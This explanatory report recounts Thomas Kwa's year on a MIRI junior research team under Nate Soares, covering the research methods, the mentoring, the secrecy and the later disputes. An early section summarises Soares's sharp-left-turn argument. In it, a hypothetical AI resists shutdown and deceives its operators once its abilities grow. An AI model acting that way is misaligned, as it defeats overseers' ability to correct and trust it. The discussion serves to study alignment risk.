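# Thomas Kwa's year of research at MIRI and what it taught about mentoring junior researchers

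## The team, the project and the research method it tried to learn

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, concerned with the risk that advanced AI escapes human control and causes human extinction. According to MIRI's own history, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to hasten the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, he had concluded that getting such a system to share human values would be a problem in its own right. Researchers now call this alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. From 2013 to 2018, MIRI concentrated on the mathematics underlying alignment. By 2020, its leaders had become pessimistic about whether their own research, or anyone else's, would produce results in time.

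Thomas Kwa worked at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023, in a small team of junior researchers whom Nate Soares loosely mentored. Soares was MIRI's executive director when the team started and became its president in June 2023, when Malo Bourgon took over the senior post. As the project was ending, Kwa discussed it in writing with two staff members of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the web forum LessWrong. Their usernames are Bird Concept and Raemon. Three of Kwa's teammates then added their own views. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) contains the exchange and is the main public record of the project. It consists of recollections, with no working papers from the time.

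The team began as three people: Vivek Hebbar, Peter Barnett and Kwa. The group centred on Hebbar, and Jeremy Gillen, a later member, still calls it "Vivek's team" in the LessWrong profile *Jeremy Gillen*. Barnett had a master's degree in physics and had been in the first cohort of MATS, a training programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors. MIRI's staff page, *Peter Barnett*, gives December 2022 as his start date, about three months later than Kwa's chronology implies. James Lucassen and Thomas Larsen joined from MATS around January 2023. Gillen, who had worked on similar topics in a project with Larsen, reports joining in May 2023.

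Kwa worked full time on the project until March 2023 and quarter time after that. He and Gillen overlapped only in the last few months, when Kwa was part time, so their differing accounts partly describe different periods of work. Soares met the team one week in every six, for about four hours a day, which comes to eight or nine weeks of contact if that pattern held all year. Soares recalls that he was happy to provide money but reluctant to give much personal attention, and that he and Hebbar settled on this schedule at Hebbar's suggestion.

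Kwa described joining as a bet on a small chance of a very large success. Hebbar had impressed him, and he hoped that something unusual would come of Hebbar's collaboration with Soares. He thought that everyone else trying to understand cognition might be going about it wrongly, and that the team might do it properly and get more than a fifth of the way to an aligned general AI. He also thought Soares might understand ways for alignment to fail that the rest of the field neglected, though he later found that the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, was already thinking about them. He hoped too that the team might publish a short, clear statement of Soares's views, or that its members might become much better researchers. Kwa judged that the last of these came closest to happening, but he added that the whole field had gained more concrete research directions in the same year, which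 makes the project's own contribution hard to separate out.

Kwa thought that, given what he knew beforehand, the team definitely would not have done better on its own. He said the whole point was to learn Soares's style of research and bet on it, and that without this nothing would have set the group apart from other beginners. Bets like this usually fail even when they are worth making, so the team's thin output, which Kwa, Gillen and Barnett all acknowledge, is weak evidence that Kwa chose badly in September 2022.

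### From the sharp left turn to idealised reasoning

The project's first subject was the "sharp left turn", Soares's name for a predicted stage at which an AI's abilities extend to new situations but its alignment does not. In his 2022 post *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares expects that some AI system will eventually master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well beyond anything in its training, and that the good behaviour it learned in training will fail at the same time.

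Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection gave our ancestors appetites for food and sex because those appetites helped them pass on their genes. Humans later became able to reason about genetic fitness, but they did not adopt it as their goal. They kept pursuing food and sex for their own sake, and invented condoms. Soares argues that many different tasks teach the same general lessons about thinking accurately and usefully, so learning systems tend to converge on the same competence. Nothing comparable draws them towards their designers' goals. A competent system also has a reason to avoid being switched off, whatever its goals are, because it can achieve little once it is off.

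Soares illustrates this with an imaginary company, OpenMind. Its staff train an AI in video games to let certain characters remove it from play, and they teach it not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft. They also find that it answers moral questions as well as any others, and conclude that alignment was easy. Then its abilities grow rapidly, the training in accepting shutdown stops working, and the system begins to deceive its operators when that is useful.

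Soares presented this as a summary of his position and left out much of the supporting argument. Others have disputed it. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes finds the comparison between AI development and human evolution a poor one and also sets out the opposite case, that alignment generalises farther than capabilities do. He traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how far an AI will act on its own and how far people will supervise it, and ends up mostly pessimistic. Kwa, after a year with the idea, did not regard it as a well-defined failure. He split it into an observation, that capabilities sometimes generalise farther than alignment under certain conditions, and a claim, that practical designs for general AI will very probably meet those conditions. He was less than 80 per cent confident that Soares's post is basically right. He also rejected Soares's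 view that alignment is about as hard as other scientific problems that humanity has solved. Kwa thinks the difficulty of problems roughly follows a power law, so a few are enormously harder than the typical one.

The team set out to characterise the sharp left turn, which meant working out the conditions involved. Barnett recalls that it began by taking existing alignment proposals and asking how each would break, and whether anything could prevent the break. This might have led to a counterpart to *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a long 2019 paper that defined a different way for training to go wrong, but the team never wrote one. It turned instead to understanding Soares's picture of the problem. Soares, as Barnett understood him, held that nobody can see how an AI will fail without understanding cognition, so the team moved towards studying cognition. Kwa describes the later aim as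 fundamental insight into idealised forms of "consequentialist cognition", meaning reasoning that picks actions for their expected results. He says the team would usually take up a problem or an angle, find it intractable or irrelevant, and drop it after a few days to a few months.

Barnett's memory of this change matters for judging the mentoring. He says Soares later seemed to think that understanding cognition had been the goal from the beginning, but Barnett does not remember it that way. He believes the team would have chosen different and better work early on if it had known. He guesses that Soares either wanted to see whether the team would find good directions unaided or thought that telling people what to do goes badly. Soares did not address this point in his reply to the dialogue, but his account gives Barnett some indirect support. Soares recalled, with the caution that he was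 remembering across a year, that Hebbar's opening question was about attempts to think concretely about the sharp left turn.

### Deconfusion, and the driver who could have swerved

The team hoped to learn deconfusion from Soares. This is the skill of making a vague or contradictory idea clear enough to state as a definite problem. In *2018 update*, Soares (2018) described the result as being able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He gave the example of infinity. At ten he wondered how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By twenty he could think about infinity coherently, because he only had to learn the concepts that Georg Cantor and later mathematicians had developed.

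MIRI hoped to do the same for words such as "optimisation" and for the idea of aiming an AI at a goal. Much of this work falls under agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what goal-directed reasoning is. Researchers in this field mostly work without experiments on existing AI systems. Soares conceded that, for the time being, they had to recognise progress mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from working demonstrations. This makes it hard for beginners to tell whether they have spent a week well without asking someone experienced.

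Kwa reconstructs the method as a two-step loop. The researcher finds two intuitions in tension, typically that something is possible and that it is impossible, then works through concrete cases and tries to prove theorems until the tension goes away. Kwa left some things out because he was unsure how much Soares would want shared.

Kwa gives two examples from other people's work. Researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley studied how a machine might infer what people want from what they do. Theorems seemed to show that behaviour alone is not enough to work this out, yet anyone watching a person do a task can usually tell roughly what that person wants. Kwa reports that the group got past this stage fairly quickly and went on to ordinary theory and experiments, which his own team never did. He guesses that the Berkeley group's problem was simpler.

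Kwa's second example, which he offers more tentatively, is Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice. You can take a closed box alone, or take both the box and a small sum beside it. A very reliable predictor has already put a large sum in the box, but only if it predicted that you would take the box alone. The box's contents are now fixed, so taking both seems certain to leave you better off. But people who reason this way predictably get only the small sum, and a rational person should not predictably lose. Kwa says that working on this conflict led Yudkowsky and others to new decision theories.

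The team's own practice exercise was about free will. Asher drives past a cliff on the way to work and feels able to swerve, but doesn't. Yet the premise is that the universe is deterministic, so Asher could not have swerved. Kwa worked through this and was unmoved, because it looked to him like just a confusion about the word "could".

In a later comment under the dialogue, Kwa explained what he thought he had missed. "Could" can refer to Asher's feeling of being able to swerve, or to what happens if one runs the deterministic universe forward. Kwa thought it better to keep examining both intuitions until one can lay out what each assumes. In his view, choosing one definition as the winner, or stopping at the conclusion that each side is right under its own definition, is like arguing over whether a taco is a sandwich, and discards the intuitions that were supposed to lead to further understanding.

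Yudkowsky takes the question further in *Possibility and Could-ness*, which explains "could" in terms of reachability. Someone planning a route notes which places they know how to reach before choosing among them, and they feel "I can get there" about every place on the list, including those they never visit. His *Thou Art Physics* adds that choosing and acting depend on a lawful world, since nobody could bring about a future that nothing determined. On this view, Asher's feeling is compatible with determinism because it belongs to a planning process that is itself part of how physics determines what Asher does.

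Levinstein and Soares explain in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that an agent following functional decision theory asks what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different output, and counts the effects wherever that procedure is running. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs a copy of the agent's reasoning, the agent should take only the one box.

Kwa could follow this reasoning once someone had laid it out, but he never learned the first step. He did not know how Soares came up with a fruitful pair of intuitions, and when teammates shared theirs, they struck him as either dumb or inscrutable. He felt much more competent at the second step, which he considers close to ordinary research. Knowing when to stop is also difficult. Readers of his comment replied that the puzzle needs a third sense of "could", for what Asher might have done in other circumstances, and that nobody can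 establish by reasoning alone that the universe is deterministic. Students don't see this difficulty when an exercise has a known answer, but the team's real problems had no answer to check against.

### An agent that could not plan to find things out

Gillen thought the team had succeeded quite often at turning confusion into concrete problems. When Raemon asked for a typical case, Gillen described one that started with the question of how an agent could keep improving its beliefs about the world without changing what its goal means. For example, if someone gives a machine a goal involving "people" and the machine later comes to describe the world in terms of particles, does the goal still refer to anything?

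Gillen wanted the simplest possible model of an agent that avoids this trouble, and built one around a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram of uncertain facts, with arrows from each fact to those it directly influences and probabilities attached to the links. Rain and a sprinkler might each have an arrow to wet grass; learning that the grass is wet then raises the probability of both. Bayes nets appealed to Gillen because an agent can replace one part of the diagram with something more detailed and leave the rest unchanged, at least sometimes including the part that defines its goal. Solomonoff induction, an idealised learning method that weighs every hypothesis a computer could express, does not allow this, because each hypothesis is a complete and separate account of the world, with no shared part that a goal could stay attached to.

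Barnett then noticed that the agent did not seem able to plan to gather evidence. Opening a drawer to look for keys, for example, is useful only because the agent will know more afterwards and act differently as a result. To plan to look, the agent must therefore represent its future self making a new plan with beliefs it does not yet have. Gillen worked through a few cases and altered the model until it seemed able to do this, which led to the problem of how an agent can model its own future planning. In further rounds, the team proposed a patch, traced its consequences in a small example, found what broke and tried again.

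This work led Gillen, not quite intentionally, to the motivation behind two older lines of MIRI research. Vingean reflection concerns how an agent can trust a successor, or a later version of itself, whose exact choices it cannot foresee. Logical induction is a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Gillen acknowledged that none of the insights were new to other people and that many problems remained unfixed. The models were mostly sketches to reason about on paper, though most versions had a world small enough for the team to have programmed them. Making a model concrete was the hard part. Flaws tended to look minor until Gillen could test them on a tiny, fully specified version, and having more toy models would have helped.

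Independently arriving at a known problem is modest evidence that the approach was sensible, and it is a kind of feedback that the free-will exercise did not give Kwa. Gillen's example fits Kwa's two steps only loosely, because Gillen did not start with a clash between "possible" and "impossible". He started with something an agent should be able to do and looked for what got in the way. Kwa had himself allowed that "two intuitions in tension" might be too specific a description. A learner who waits for a striking paradox could miss confusions that show up only once there is a model to find flaws in.

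### How the dialogue came about

Bird Concept posted the opening question on 6 September 2023, using a LessWrong feature for written conversations that was then new. Kwa began answering on 15 September and gave most of his account that day. Gillen joined on 18 September to push back on its tone, Hebbar added a short note on the 23rd, and Barnett added a longer one on the 24th. Lucassen and Larsen did not take part. The facilitators also influenced what was discussed. Raemon was already interested in how people can get quicker and clearer feedback on confusing research, and asked about it repeatedly. Kwa later thanked both facilitators, saying that he might never have written the account without them. *Thomas Kwa*, his LessWrong profile, dates the publication to 2 October. Moderators later moved many of the readers' comments to a second thread.

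The participants wrote the dialogue without Soares and contacted him only afterwards. Kwa posted Soares's reply on 27 September. Soares warned that he had done little more than skim the beginning and a few of the other contributions. He mainly added context he thought was missing, about how the mentoring had come about and what he remembered of Kwa's search for concrete problems.

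## Why the project produced little: five accounts

None of the participants claimed the project had made real progress on alignment. They disagreed about why it hadn't. They also disagreed about how much this counted against the project, because most of them thought they had learned a great deal.

In the dialogue by Bird Concept and colleagues, Kwa first cited a shortage of concrete problems, meaning problems stated clearly enough to tell whether an attempt had solved them. He noticed the shortage around March 2023 and went part time because of it. He also thought the team had no clear account of how its work would make AI safer. As a result, members would try something, learn very little about whether it had worked, and move on. Kwa blamed the team's inexperience, Soares's "somewhat eccentric" method and the difficulty of communicating with him. He felt annoyed or angry about the year but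 held little resentment towards Soares, who he thought had acted rationally given his own views. Kwa did learn to think more concretely about cognition, which he took to be the main skill Soares wanted to teach.

Kwa attributed part of the communication problem to how Soares explained things. He recalled Soares stating surprising claims about alignment as though they were obvious, and using analogies that didn't help. For example, when the team proposed training an AI to have some useful property, Soares tried to point out that it might learn the property badly by saying that one could train Kwa to predict Magnus Carlsen's chess moves and Kwa still wouldn't be able to beat grandmasters. Barnett also remembered the two sides talking past each other. He wrote in *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa’s MIRI Research Experience* (2023), the second thread of readers' comments, that better communication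 would have made the project more efficient. In the same thread, Soares described such difficulties as symmetrical, though he thought his seniority gave him more responsibility for making conversations go well.

Gillen was much more positive. He said he had learned more in the previous six months than in any other part of his life, and he thought Soares had done a good job given what Soares was trying to do. In the last few months, Soares had looked over the team's research, pointed out where it was going wrong and taught them to spot similar mistakes. Gillen called this "incredibly valuable". He agreed that the project had failed if the standard was solving any part of alignment, and he estimated that communication problems had slowed it by about a factor of two.

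That is a large loss, but it would explain only part of why the project produced little. If Gillen is right, the team would have made twice as much progress without the problem, and that would still have been modest. But his estimate may be too low for the early months, because he joined in May 2023, when his teammates already knew about the difficulties and could prepare him for them.

Hebbar did not share Kwa's sense that there was nothing concrete to work on. Around the end of June 2023 he had started on a direction that still somewhat excited him in September, and he said this definitely would not have happened without Soares's mentoring. His problem was far from formally defined, but he had enough of a feel for it to make progress. He thought he was naturally more comfortable than Kwa with open-ended problems. He also said that working on such a problem depends on having a particular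 intuition, so a person who can work on it may not be able to hand it to anyone else. This would explain why Hebbar had a problem to work on while Kwa, on the same team, did not.

Barnett described his view as between Kwa's and Gillen's. The lack of progress disappointed him, and he thought the team had often lost several months at a time to work that Soares did not consider promising. But he felt he had become much better at thinking about alignment, and could now partly predict how Soares would expect a proposal to fail. He credited Soares with most of what he had learned, and would probably still have joined the project had he known how it would go.

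Outsiders can't easily judge how much this skill is worth. Barnett believed that almost nobody outside MIRI had its picture of the problem, and that the picture was very hard to get from MIRI's published work. One reader replied that groups who believe they alone understand something have a poor track record. Another thought that MIRI's published discussions from 2021 and 2022 conveyed the picture fairly well. Learning to predict Soares's objections is useful if they are right, but if they are wrong, Barnett has mostly learned what Soares thinks. Barnett was still working out whether he agreed with Soares.

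Soares attributed many of the project's faults, which would otherwise look like unforced errors, to the reluctant, part-time terms on which he had agreed to mentor Hebbar and some of Hebbar's friends. He also objected that the hopes driving the project had not been his. In *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa’s MIRI Research Experience* he wrote that he had meant to work directly with Hebbar and give him a budget to hire other people. He regarded them as Hebbar's employees and did not at first plan to work with them. Then Hebbar began asking whether one of them could join a call, and over several months this grew into Soares sitting in a room with the whole team and giving feedback on everyone's work.

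Barnett had some sympathy with this. He wrote that Soares had not really signed up to be a mentor, but that the team had come to expect mentoring from him anyway. Kwa had known that Soares's time would be limited, but he had joined to bet on what Hebbar and Soares might achieve together, and that bet depended on the team learning how Soares worked. On these accounts, nobody had clearly taken on the job of telling the junior members when to stop. They looked to Soares for direction, while he thought of them as working for Hebbar, who had little more research experience than they did.

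### The meetings and the lost months

Kwa thought the meeting schedule was bad for feedback. He would have preferred a short meeting every week, but Soares said this would be a greater burden on him. Neither put figures on the choice, but by this report's arithmetic, four hours a day for five days every six weeks comes to about 173 hours a year. This is roughly consistent with a comment in *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa’s MIRI Research Experience* that puts Soares's time with the team at over 200 hours. A one-hour weekly meeting would have come to only 52 hours a year, so Kwa's preferred schedule could have meant about 70 per cent less time with Soares.

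Weekly meetings would also have meant much shorter waits. Under the actual schedule, someone who made a mistake just after Soares left on a Friday had to wait 38 days for the next meeting. For a mistake made at a random time, the average wait would have been about 17 days. With weekly meetings, the longest wait would have been seven days and the average three and a half. The team dropped many of its directions within a few days or weeks, so some must have begun and ended between two visits, and Soares never saw those while they were active.

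The long visits may still have suited part of the project, since learning how someone thinks probably takes long conversations. Catching a mistake can take minutes, and an extra 15 minutes in each week without a visit would have added only about 11 hours a year. But Soares had said that frequent meetings were a burden for him, and if that was because they interrupted his other work, even short calls might have been too much. The team did have an open text channel with him, but one member reported that it was not as useful as talking.

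The schedule does not explain Barnett's complaint, however. If the team spent three months on something Soares thought unpromising, he would have visited about twice in that time. Either he did not say clearly enough that he thought it unpromising, or the team did not understand him. Barnett thought it partly fair for Soares to hold back if he was testing the team's research judgement, but wished Soares had said so. Barnett also pointed out that if you tell people to do things, they sometimes do them. More frequent meetings would have helped only if Soares had used them to say which work he thought was a waste of time.

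### Two side projects and two memories of them

Kwa's side projects show how such a misunderstanding could last for months. Frustrated by the lack of concrete problems, he asked what research Soares would approve of outside the main direction. They came up with two ideas. One was to build a system with readable inner workings that could solve Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that is ambiguous without knowledge of the world. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. The other idea was to understand how neural networks perform style transfer, such as redrawing a photograph in a particular painter's style.

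Kwa worked on these on and off for a few months and made little progress. When he went back for advice, Soares said he had never been very excited about either. In Kwa's paraphrase, Soares did not see the relevance but thought the work might not be totally useless if Kwa found it exciting.

Soares remembered Kwa repeatedly asking how he could learn abstract research skills by studying a small language model's internals. Soares would reply that it would be nice if one could. When Kwa proposed a project, Soares said he didn't see how it would work, but that Kwa should try it if he thought he would learn something. Soares was partly trying to teach him to follow his own curiosity and learn from the result. Kwa then reported that the project had felt fake. Soares answered that if he could see a way to solve alignment with small experiments like that, he would be doing them himself.

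The two accounts may not describe the same conversations, since Soares did not mention Winograd schemas or style transfer. In both, Soares doubted the projects were relevant, but they differ on whether Kwa knew this when he started. Kwa had asked for work that Soares would approve of and took the answer as a recommendation, while Soares thought he was giving permission. Soares's advice also suited Kwa badly, because a student who asks which projects are worthwhile does not yet have a strong curiosity to follow. If Soares had said at the start that he expected nothing from either project, Kwa could have decided whether to spend the months on them.

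### How hard the practice should have been

Gillen found Kwa's frustration with the lack of ready-made problems odd, because he thought learning to turn vague confusion into concrete problems was the point of the exercise. He saw several successes, though the team spent most of its time on other things and most directions led nowhere useful. Kwa wished someone had "spoon-fed" the team concrete computer science problems, but he had already recognised that this did not fit well with the project's goals.

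Kwa replied that the shortage made the work less fun and suggested that the team was progressing too slowly, either because of inexperience or because there was nothing to find. His main concern was that the team was completing well under half of its tasks. He argued that someone practising a skill should choose tasks they can complete at least half the time. Raemon agreed that this problem was central and wanted someone to design a curriculum for practising deconfusion.

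Kwa offered the figure as a rule of thumb, without evidence. Whether the team met it also depends on what counts as a task. If a task is a whole research direction, the team failed nearly every time, as even Gillen's description implies. But Gillen's work on a simple model of an agent involved many smaller tasks, such as proposing a change and checking it against an example. He could finish these and learn from them even when the larger question stayed open. Kwa, by contrast, reported that the team abandoned several directions because they were intractable or irrelevant, and that he felt he had learned very little from doing so. A beginner can probably cope with a very low success rate on big questions if the steps along the way give clear results, and Kwa seems to have had few such steps.

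Timing may also account for some of the disagreement. Barnett noticed a sharp improvement around June 2023, when the team understood what Soares wanted from it and began to learn specific research methods, but he thought this came too late. Hebbar's promising direction also dates from the end of June, and the mentoring Gillen valued most came in the last few months. Kwa was working only quarter time by then, so he missed much of the project's best part.

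### Inexperience, and a critic who came at the end

Everyone who discussed the team's research experience thought more would have helped. According to Kwa, nobody except Barnett had more than a year and a half of it, and many had only been through MATS. Kwa had heard that general research experience matters, but after this project he really believed it. He argued that in some fields it is very hard to find an approach that is both tractable and relevant, and that research lacking either quality is useless. He advised anyone in a similar position to have a few years of research behind them and to understand Soares's views better than he had at the start. Deep knowledge of another field, such as machine learning or microeconomics, might also bring new ideas.

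Inexperience made the team worse at using earlier research. It worked partly on symbolic AI, the older approach in which programs reason with explicit rules and symbols. Members studied SAT solvers, which look for a way to make a complicated logical statement true. They read a few papers and wrote their own version of a standard algorithm, which learns a new rule each time its choices lead to a contradiction. Kwa thought they should have looked at other areas too, such as logic, and he still did not know why most attempts at symbolic AI had failed. Gillen agreed that the team sometimes neglected earlier work, but he had also wasted time on irrelevant papers when he should have started from scratch. An experienced colleague could have helped with both mistakes.

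Earlier criticism from an outsider could also have helped. On 15 September 2023, Kwa wrote that the team had recently spoken to Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. Shlegeris pointed out so many problems with the research, and with how the team expected it to be useful, that Kwa would have left earlier if he had heard them sooner. The most important was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for many easy discoveries to remain.

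This challenged the main assumption behind Kwa's bet, that the team had an unusual approach. If many capable people had already thought along similar lines, they would probably have found the easy results, leaving beginners with the hard ones. Gillen's work fits this, since it led him back to questions that MIRI had studied years before. But Shlegeris's criticism applies most directly to the team's ideas. Soares had kept most of his own ideas from the team, and those might still have been unusual. The criticism also did not settle the matter for everyone, since Gillen and Hebbar both still had problems they wanted to pursue. One conversation near the end of the project, though, gave Kwa a reason to leave that the year of work had not.

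### Secrecy and its price

Concern about infohazards gave the team a reason to avoid talking to other alignment researchers. An infohazard is information that could do harm if it spread, in this case ideas that might speed up the building of dangerous AI. As Kwa described the theory, Soares and Yudkowsky had a way of thinking that was good for alignment but also for making AI more capable, and these conversations might spread it among other researchers and eventually to companies such as OpenAI.

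Soares kept most of his specific ideas about how cognition works secret from the team. As Kwa understood it, Soares reasoned that good researchers could do good work without these ideas, and that the team was too unlikely to succeed for the benefit of sharing them to justify the risk. This reasoning overlooks researchers who would succeed only with the extra help, and a mentor matters most to them. Kwa was not sure that full access would have made the project more successful, but he thought it more likely than not.

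Kwa also described a single "info bubble" around the project. Members could share their own ideas as they saw fit, but needed Soares's approval to share ideas that came from him. Bird Concept asked how anyone could tell the difference if Soares suggested an abstract way of looking at a problem and someone else used it to reach a new conclusion. Kwa agreed that this was a serious problem, because the whole purpose of the project was to absorb Soares's way of thinking. Before sharing anything, members would have needed a long conversation about which earlier ideas it had come from. Kwa thought this strongly discouraged them from sharing at all.

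Bird Concept compared this with the Manhattan Project, which divided its work so that few people understood the whole. Kwa had heard similar complaints from former MIRI employees but thought his team's position was different. The team had to find and solve part of the problem from scratch, without Soares's detailed ideas, rather than being given a well-defined piece of a larger plan.

In the comments under the dialogue, a reader called the theory behind the secrecy extraordinary and asked for evidence. A team member replied with a very rough estimate, putting the chance that the mindset was useful for building more capable AI at perhaps 15 per cent. If it was useful, they thought it had about a 15 per cent chance of spreading if the team was careful, and 50 per cent if members talked to many people without publishing. The total risk was therefore about 2 per cent with care and 7.5 per cent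 without. The same person had earlier put the chance of usefulness at 45 per cent, which would raise those figures to about 7 and 22.5 per cent.

Even a small risk of leaking dangerous ideas can outweigh the benefits of a project that will probably fail. Suppose a major success would do as much good as a major leak would do harm. A team with a 1 per cent chance of success and a 5 per cent chance of causing a leak would do five times as much expected harm as good. Inexperience makes this worse because it lowers the chance of success but not necessarily the chance of a leak, since the dangerous ideas come from the mentor.

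The estimate supports avoiding wide discussion better than it supports avoiding private conversations with a trusted critic. On its figures, talking widely adds about five percentage points of risk, which is a lot for a team whose chance of success may be smaller than that. A private conversation should add far less, and the one with Shlegeris shows how valuable it could be. The estimate also leaves out any good the mindset might do by spreading among alignment researchers. Kwa concluded that the team had been too cautious. It was stuck, which suggested that its ideas were not very dangerous, and a breakthrough was unlikely to come all at once, so the team could have worked openly until it began to get impressive results and then gone private. Gillen, however, found the restrictions basically reasonable.

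Soares made two corrections in the comments. He thought some of his ideas might speed up AI development, but he was not confident that any particular one would work, since most ideas don't. He also said that the team had misunderstood the rules. Under his agreement with Hebbar, the others answered to Hebbar on privacy and were to follow his judgement, and Soares had tried several times to tell them so. The team member who had given the estimate then amended the comment to say that Soares had demanded secrecy only in a couple of cases, and that the team had usually preferred to ask him. Members sought approval from Soares, whom they met one week in six. If he remembered the agreement correctly, Hebbar could have settled most questions about sharing on the day they came up.

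## Harsh feedback, advance warning and MIRI's response

In the dialogue by Bird Concept and colleagues, Kwa recalled that Soares became visibly distressed and sad when he thought a team member had misunderstood something or taken a wrong approach. Kwa thought this had taught the team to voice less disagreement. He disagreed with Soares on many points and guessed that Soares could probably have persuaded him on about a third of them. But he was too afraid to raise all his disagreements, and he expected Soares would stop talking to him out of despair if he did.

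If Kwa's guess was right, keeping quiet deprived him of the chance to correct many of his own mistakes. It also kept information from Soares. A mentor who meets a team one week in six relies on questions and objections to learn what its members have misunderstood, and a team that holds back will seem to understand more than it does. This may be one reason the team could spend months on work that Soares thought unpromising.

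Barnett gave the fullest account of the meetings in *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa’s MIRI Research Experience*. He described asking a question, perhaps a confused one, and getting "something of a rant" that made him feel dumb for asking. Soares often seemed to answer a different question or to assume the least intelligent reading of what someone said, and it was hard to interrupt him to say so. Barnett thought it took a lot of fortitude to stand up to this, and that people could eventually give up. He remembered feeling rough after bad days and extremely relieved after good ones.

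Barnett conceded that the team's questions often turned out to be confused, which he thought normal in research that aims to work out which questions make sense. He objected to the delivery, and thought Soares could have given basically the same feedback without making people sad or frustrated. He also recognised that working with the team was taxing for Soares, who could have refused to talk to them. Conversations about anything other than alignment, he said, were often fun and kind. Barnett thought the pain was worth it if Soares's picture of alignment is right and painful meetings are the only way to learn it. But he doubted that the meetings had to be so hard, and thought easier ones would very likely have been more productive.

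Another team member wrote that by his own "somewhat idiosyncratic" standards Soares had been about as respectful as Kwa, and that he himself seemed unusually compatible with Soares's style. This was almost certainly Gillen, since other people in the thread refer to the comment as his and it fits his account of the mentoring in the dialogue. One of his teammates broadly agreed but still found Soares difficult to work with. People in the same meetings came away with quite different impressions, probably in part because of temperament.

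After the dialogue came out, readers described their own bad experiences with Soares, and the argument about them took over much of the comment section. Kwa felt that this distracted from questions he cared about more, such as whether secrecy slows research and how new researchers can stop flailing, so a LessWrong moderator moved the comments to the second thread. The moderator also somewhat regretted having promoted the post, because the site normally avoids promoting posts about community politics.

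A thread like this tends to attract people with complaints. One commenter, who had talked to a range of current and former MIRI employees, said a fair number had basically fine interactions with Soares. KurtB, a former operations contractor, complained that Soares had repeatedly been angry and hostile towards operations staff over small matters in 2017 and 2018. Soares apologised and said the descriptions seemed accurate but left out some context.

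### Frustration with Turner, despair with the team

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who has also mentored at MATS, talked with Soares about research for about an hour and a half on 19 July 2022, roughly two months before Kwa's project began. According to Turner's notes and emails, Soares repeatedly said that he had not yet ruled out some uncharitable explanation of how Turner was reasoning. Turner reports that Soares did this because more polite statements did not seem to be getting his point across. The conversation killed Turner's excitement about engaging with MIRI's circle and damaged his excitement about alignment theory. Soares later expressed regret to him. In the thread, Soares wrote that he thought an onlooker would have described him as visibly frustrated, with a raised voice, and mean in some of his replies.

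Soares said that something different had gone wrong with Hebbar's team, and that he had felt despair with them rather than the frustration he had felt with Turner. He thought an onlooker at the team's meetings would have seen someone sad and pained who spoke quietly, struggled to find the right words and wandered into annoying parables, as if he didn't really expect any of it to work. He could not recall getting frustrated with Kwa or his teammates as he had with Turner, though he said he might have forgotten. He took the lack of frustration as a decent amount of evidence that he had improved.

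Kwa's memory of a distressed and sad mentor fits this description well. Barnett's account fits it less well, since it says Soares could easily "bulldoze" people in conversation, and Soares had used much the same word for what he believed he had avoided with the team. The difference between the two accounts matters for judging whether Soares had improved, but probably matters less for what the team learned, because a student whose questions visibly pain a mentor also has a reason to stop asking them.

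Turner also passed on second-hand reports that people had cried while talking to Soares about research and that one employee had dreaded meeting him. Soares acknowledged in the thread that some people reported distress when he talked to them while he was feeling hopeless. He said that he already avoided most such conversations, but sometimes misjudged how hopeful he would feel or let people badger him into talking.

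Soares said that, as the senior person, he offered apologies instead of criticisms when conversations went badly. But he did not accept that he had broken local norms. He thought people in the community follow different rules of conversation, and each side in a bad exchange violates rules that the other considers basic. In his view, they do share a practice of stopping to discuss the problem and then trying another way of talking, which he said he was very open to doing. He added that he might change his mind about the norms if the commenters all disagreed.

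Turner called this "preposterous". He said that when he asked Soares not to insult his reasoning, this simple request turned into a complicated and painful negotiation. He said he was asking for ordinary professional courtesy, and that people who fell well short of it without the other person's consent should face social consequences.

One commenter invented a conversation to show why the two sides might struggle to agree. In it, a junior researcher proposes an idea, and a senior researcher points out a flaw that is an instance of a general problem. The junior researcher patches the flaw. The senior researcher replies that the general problem is still there, that more patches will only make it harder to see, and that the junior researcher should instead look for the whole class of problem. The junior researcher feels dismissed. The commenter thought the senior researcher could have been more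 graceful but hadn't broken any norm, because the criticism was important and any honest version of it might hurt.

This fairly describes a real difficulty, and it resembles what happened when the team proposed ways to align an AI and Soares explained why they would fail. But it doesn't fully address Barnett's complaint. He didn't object to hearing that his questions were confused, but he thought Soares could have told him so without making him feel bad for asking.

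Another commenter pointed out that academics often think each other's work is hopeless, say so honestly, and still leave each other feeling respected. Soares replied that this seemed to require some remaining hope that the conversation would make progress, as well as a lot of shared concepts and background knowledge. He found it much harder without that hope. Beginners have little of that background, so by his account they would be among the hardest people for him to be both honest and encouraging with.

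### Who warned whom

After the July 2022 conversation, Turner wrote to Soares that he had not consented to being treated this way and would have declined to talk if he had known. Soares apologised by email. He wrote that he should give his list of warnings to anyone who asked to discuss alignment ideas with him, not only to new collaborators, and called this obvious in hindsight. At the time, he gave the warnings aloud from notes. He then set out to turn the notes into a written document, which became his communication handbook.

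Soares recalled warning Hebbar when he took him on. He said that on a long walk he had listed reasons why working with him might be unpleasant, including that he sometimes became very frustrated, and that Hebbar had said he was not too worried. Hebbar at first did not remember this. He later had a faint memory of it but could not tell whether it was real, because he had probably had similar conversations with other people about burnout at MIRI. He mostly deferred to Soares on the facts. Turner had originally written that none of the recent hires he spoke to had received a warning, and he corrected this in Hebbar's case. But he thought a warning someone could forget was not good enough.

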